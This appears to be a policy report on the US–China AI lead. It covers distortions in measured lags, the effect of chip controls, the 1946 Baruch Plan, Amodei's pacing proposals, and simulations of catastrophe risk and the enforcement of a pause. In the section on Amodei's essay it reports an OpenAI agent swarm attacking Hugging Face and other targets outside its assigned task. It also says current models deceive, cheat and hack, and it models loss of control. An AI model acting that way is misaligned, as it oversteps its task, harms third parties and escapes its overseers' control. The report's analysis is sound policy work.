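Anthropic uses a looser test, based on when a rival can first do a particular thing at all. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks without human help, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. This date may matter more to a defender than an average score, since one working attack is enough to do damage.

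### What distorts the figures

All these measures count from the day a leading model becomes public, but its developer has had it for longer. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got a model of that class, Fable 5, only on 9 June, 105 days later. Raschka puts Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind the leaders because it matches Fable 5. Counted from February, Ergo would be roughly 280 days behind. A leader that holds its models back for longer therefore shortens the measured lag, even if its rivals move no faster. Followers also have unreleased models, but they have a strong reason to publish any model that makes them appear to have caught up.

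The choice of benchmarks can change the answer just as much. By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI, which had chosen its tests before seeing any results and included some private ones, put it eight months behind. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 6 percentage points, because both models got nearly everything right. On a private test of rewriting software in another language, it trailed by 34 points. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the questions by accident, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

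A model's results in one field are a poor guide to its results in another. Kimi K3 did very well on general indexes in July, but it scored 32.2 percent overall in a British and American government assessment of hacking, where leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. CAISI called the assessment's results preliminary. A lag can also be deliberate, as when Moonshot limited the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

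Distillation can make a developer look closer to the leader than it is, because a distilled model may score well on the tests its developer aimed at and less well elsewhere. A short lag that depends on distillation could also widen if the leader stopped the distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that developers can distil a strong reasoning model with about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Its guess, based on patchy evidence, is that distillation lets a developer manage with several times less compute.

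### Did the chip controls gain any time?

Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind. If it would have been two months behind without the export controls, the controls have widened the lag by four months. If it would have been six months behind anyway, they have not widened it. The measured lag is the same in both cases, so neither critics nor defenders of the controls can prove their case by citing the lag alone.

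The figures can easily mislead because a lag can have causes other than export controls. American controls do not stop Amazon from buying chips, yet its model, Ergo, is about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo's lag must have another cause, such as how much effort Amazon has put into open-weight models, and similar causes may explain part of China's lag.

Comparing the lag before and after the controls would help, but the controls began in October 2022 and Epoch AI's figures on Chinese models start in 2023. The effect may also be too small to detect. Under the model's assumptions, halving Chinese compute would add 0.4 to 3.1 months to a six-month lag, and published measures of the lag range from three to ten months.

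The most useful missing number is how much compute each Chinese developer has, including smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI guesses that the lag has stayed steady because the compute gap between the two countries has changed little, but says there is not enough data on total budgets. If that guess is right, the controls have so far done little to widen the gap, perhaps because buyers got around them, and better enforcement is needed. If Chinese developers have instead fallen further behind in compute but kept up in capability, the controls did reduce their compute, and copying or better algorithms made up for it. That would call for better protection against copying.

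The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Analysts could measure its impact directly by using the same private tests before and after that date to compare developers that relied heavily on rented American chips with developers that relied on Chinese ones. If the first group's lag rose from six months to ten and the second group's from six to seven, the rule would have added about three months to the first group's lag. Economists used the same kind of comparison to study the American export rule of 2007.

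This would work only if nothing else affected the two groups differently, but American companies were strengthening their defences against distillation at about the same time. To separate the two causes, analysts would need to know which developers had been distilling and how much it had helped them. A developer could measure the benefit by training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, but Chinese companies have little reason to publish the result.

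## What the leader can do with the time, and what it costs

The value of a delay depends on how the leader uses it as well as how long it lasts. A leader that gains two years and does nothing faces the same rival with the same weapon two years later. The leader can instead use the time to extend its lead, build defences, make the technology safer, or negotiate limits while it still has something to offer.

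Occasionally another event removes the danger before the delay ends. The saboteurs at Vemork only had to hold up the German reactor until Germany surrendered, but a leader in peacetime has no such event to wait for.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to negotiate within a year of Hiroshima. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would know at once and still have plants of their own.

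The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, but only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban the bomb, the United States would destroy its stock within three months, and talks about controls would follow. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. Two days after his speech, the Soviet government set the date for its first bomb test.

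The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and by 1948 the commission had reported that it was deadlocked.

The order of concessions was a bigger obstacle than the veto, although the quarrel over the veto got more attention. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories and stopped its programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would have known how to build more. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm without inspectors to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

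A more generous offer would probably have failed too, since Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945 and had good reason to want a bomb. But the Americans saw little need to offer more. Baruch, like General Groves, expected the Soviet Union to take a long time to build a bomb, so he believed the United States could insist on its terms.

### What the United States had to show by 1949

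| Use of the time | Result by August 1949 |
|---|---|
| Extending the lead | About 170 bombs, and more efficient designs tested in 1948 |
| Building defences | Aircraft able to detect a foreign test and a new alliance with Western Europe, but little radar cover at home |
| Negotiating | No agreement on atomic weapons |

The United States built most of its bombs late in its nuclear monopoly. It had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Many wartime scientists had gone home, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford were wearing out. In April 1947 Lilienthal, by then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman how few bombs there were and that none was assembled. Truman did not order an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb until January 1950, after the Soviet test.

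The detection aircraft were a better use of the time. The Air Force received the order to build a detection system in September 1947, and two years later the system detected the first Soviet test within days. If officials had trusted Groves's forecast completely, they could have put off building it for a decade.

The United States gained less from its nuclear monopoly than many people expected. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 even though only the Americans had the bomb. Fear of it may, however, have kept him from shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city.

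### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to develop their most advanced models more slowly than they could. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their assigned task, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

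He thinks the people who called for a pause in 2023 had no good answer for what researchers would do with the time. Studying the dangers of AI on 2023's models, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can examine why and test remedies. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants AI to be used.

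The plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

According to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down by themselves only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Pacing AI development therefore also depends on slowing those projects. In the same essay, Amodei asks Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

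If the AI Futures Project's estimate of the catch-up time is right, a one-year halt would use up the entire lead. A two-year halt would require a longer lead or an agreement with China.

### How much time a waiting period gains

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law requiring a company that has trained a significantly better model to wait before using it to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

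In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. He generously assumed that the long wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
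| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Postponing the training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. The 126-day delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to one AI model after another. It is still short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

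These results agree partly because they come from one model, and their ranges are wide. Even so, the waiting period would have to be about three times as effective as Gould and Bostock estimate to gain one year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's 14 days are hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little.

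Amodei writes that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first and because AI promises great benefits. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay in AI would impose the same loss on other families, and any estimate of the value of pacing has to count that loss. In December he said he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

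### Forethought's case that pacing is affordable

In an analysis published in October by Forethought, a research organisation, Parrack argues that the American lead in research is the wrong thing to guard, because a few months' lead matters much less than the American advantage in compute, which he puts at about 9 to 1. He uses "pacing" to mean limiting frontier research, for example by capping the compute spent on it, while companies continue to put AI to use.

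In his calculation, the leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that it does research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because many experiments have to wait for the results of others. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, which gives about the same figure. The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's research speed with less than a third of its own compute, and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

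The leader can also use its extra compute to run finished models. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and China uses half of its compute for research. If the American laboratories together use the same amount for research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5. The United States could then run 17 times as much AI in its economy and armed forces, even if both sides' models were equally good.

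Parrack adds that pacing may not slow companies much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. Companies could also use the time to protect their models from spies.

The second part of the arithmetic holds up well. With a ratio of 7 to 1, which other estimates suggest, the United States would still have 13 times as much compute as China left for using AI. The first part leaves out copying by Chinese laboratories. If American laboratories only matched the speed of Chinese laboratories' own research, copying would close most of the gap between them. Parrack suggests that the United States could grow its lead by spending twice as much compute on research as China. In the battery example, this would make the leader's research about 1.4 times as fast as the follower's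 own, and the lead would shrink from 30 points to about 3. The lead would grow only if the United States had first stopped nearly all copying.

Parrack considers three objections:

- China might pool its compute while American companies could not. A Chinese project with 3.5 times the compute of today's leading Chinese laboratory would match the leading American one. American companies would need permission to respond in kind, since competition law limits what they can do together.
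- Export controls might fail. In Rhodium Group's most favourable scenario for China, the American advantage falls to 3 to 1 by 2030. If the leading laboratory's advantage shrank in proportion, it would do research less than 10 percent faster than its Chinese counterpart.
- The United States might lose its lead by accident. Gan's model suggests that it could recover. A follower that overtakes has nobody left to copy, and in one simulation a leader that waits three years still reaches the final level of capability first, less than four months after restarting. That is little comfort if the follower can do something irreversible while it is ahead.

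Pacing therefore looks affordable for a year or two, as long as chip controls hold and laboratories become much harder to copy from.

### The AI Futures Project's Plans A and B

The AI Futures Project agrees that companies should slow down but doubts that a year or two is enough. Lifland writes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, even if AI helps with the safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States will probably need an agreement with China.

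Plan A describes such an agreement. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart it in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to negotiate. The United States should turn to Plan B only if China seems determined to race whatever happens. Under Plan B, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China, while their government tried to slow China down.

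A pause at home would also slow China somewhat. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from.

The disagreement with Amodei is mainly about how long it takes to make very powerful AI safe, which nobody has measured. If it takes 18 months, a longer lead and strict chip controls might be enough. If it takes ten years, past delaying tactics offer little hope of holding back a capable rival that long, so the leader needs the rival's consent.

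### What a pause does to the risk in Gan's simulations

Gan quantifies these choices by simulating the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Each simulated month carries some chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Stronger models and faster progress raise that chance, and accumulated safety research lowers it.

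If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety work, and to 27 percent if both countries pause for 12 months.

These results follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 percent chance that the leader's own development, at full speed, ends in catastrophe. He writes this chance as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, so H is 1.39. In the simulation, a year of ordinary safety research multiplies the hazard at every later stage by 0.36, which reduces H to 0.50 and the chance of catastrophe to 39 percent. Gan chose 0.36 to roughly match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the risk to about 40 percent. The simulation therefore can't be used as evidence that a year of safety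 research helps this much.

It is more useful for comparing ways to use the same lead. In the next table, the follower keeps racing and only the leader's actions change.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for the first 12 months and works on safety | 29% |
| Always spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% |
| Always spends 0.85% on capability research, just enough to stay ahead, and 25% on safety | 67% |
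| Always does its research with an older model | 87% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

The leader that spends 0.85 percent gains the most time. It stretches the 18 months to 47 and still finishes first, so a leader can slow down by far more than its lead and stay ahead, contrary to Amodei's rule. But it gains little safety, because the follower, which learns about safety half as fast, stays close behind for years with dangerous systems of its own.

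The last two policies reduce the risk from the leader's own systems but raise the total risk. They slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and let the follower almost catch up. This is awkward for Amodei, because his waiting period also makes companies do research with an older model. His preferred way of pacing, which blocks models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities, resembles the risk ceiling. Gan's rules differ in detail from Amodei's, so the percentages don't apply to his proposals, but the reasoning behind them might if China kept racing.

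The simulations also give a price for delaying the rival. Halving diffusion cuts the risk from 29 percent to 25 if the leader still pauses for 12 months. If it uses the extra time to pause for 15 months, the risk falls to 18 percent. **More than half of the benefit comes from what the leader does with the extra months.**

The figures above apply if the first country to finish also makes the other's systems safe, for example by intervening to stop a dangerous project. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 99 percent in a race and 94 percent with a unilateral pause. A slower transition also weakens the case for pausing alone. If the transition takes 36 months rather than 18, the best unilateral pause leaves a risk of 49 percent.

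### Why an agreement gets harder to enforce

In the simulations, a 12-month mutual pause is hardly safer than a unilateral one of the same length, but a mutual pause can last longer. The risk falls to 7 percent after 24 months and to about 2 percent after 36, if both countries comply and the first to finish ends the danger.

Compliance becomes harder to police as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly restarts, it has the same gap to close as on the first day of the pause, but more compute to close it with.

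| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Is detection after ten months soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | Barely |
| 12 | 8.6 months | No |
| 18 | 7.1 months | No |
| 24 | 5.7 months | No |

Inspections therefore have to get faster every year. Gan adds costs and benefits for both governments and finds that they would keep paying for enough monitoring until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan has no evidence for the values he gives to survival and control, so the dates only illustrate the problem. The problem is still serious for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years. Limits on new chips would probably help most, since the growth of compute shortens the time available.

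A wide compute gap also makes it easier to respond to cheating. A follower that is six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and no need to copy, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Chip controls therefore help enforce an agreement, although they may make it harder to reach one.

### How the rival sees the delay

China's Commerce Ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan also quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while calling for restrictions to slow China and widen the American lead. Beijing wants the chips, so it has an interest in making this objection. But the objection closely resembles the Soviet one of 1946, because the leader is again protecting its own advantage while asking the follower to accept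 limits.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and to give up the throttling in exchange for a deal under which both countries pace their AI development. Controls are more useful in such a negotiation if the United States is willing to ease them in return for inspections, because a leader that treats its controls as permanent can bargain only with new threats.

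Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, doubts that a lead is worth as much as Amodei thinks. He accepts that democracies need strong AI, but asks which abilities the lead covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, engineers and energy to build drones. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey whichever state is ahead.

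His first criticism is strong for drones but weaker for hacking, where a better model can do damage without a factory. His second applies to any plan that assumes that winning the race makes the leader safe. The atomic monopoly partly supports him, since even sole possession of the bomb could not keep West Berlin open or win Soviet consent to inspections.

A large lead may also provoke the follower. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became lasting. A leader that announces it is using a delay to get permanently ahead gives its rival a reason to act before the delay ends.

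Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports the three chip-control bills that Amodei backs. But he objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that its safety practices spread to other companies, because the strategy also encourages those companies to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

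Preparing for inspections is a much smaller burden on the leader than racing or pausing. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement before either government has decided to sign one. If the methods are ready when a pause begins, inspectors can start work while a follower that cheated would still need a year to catch up.
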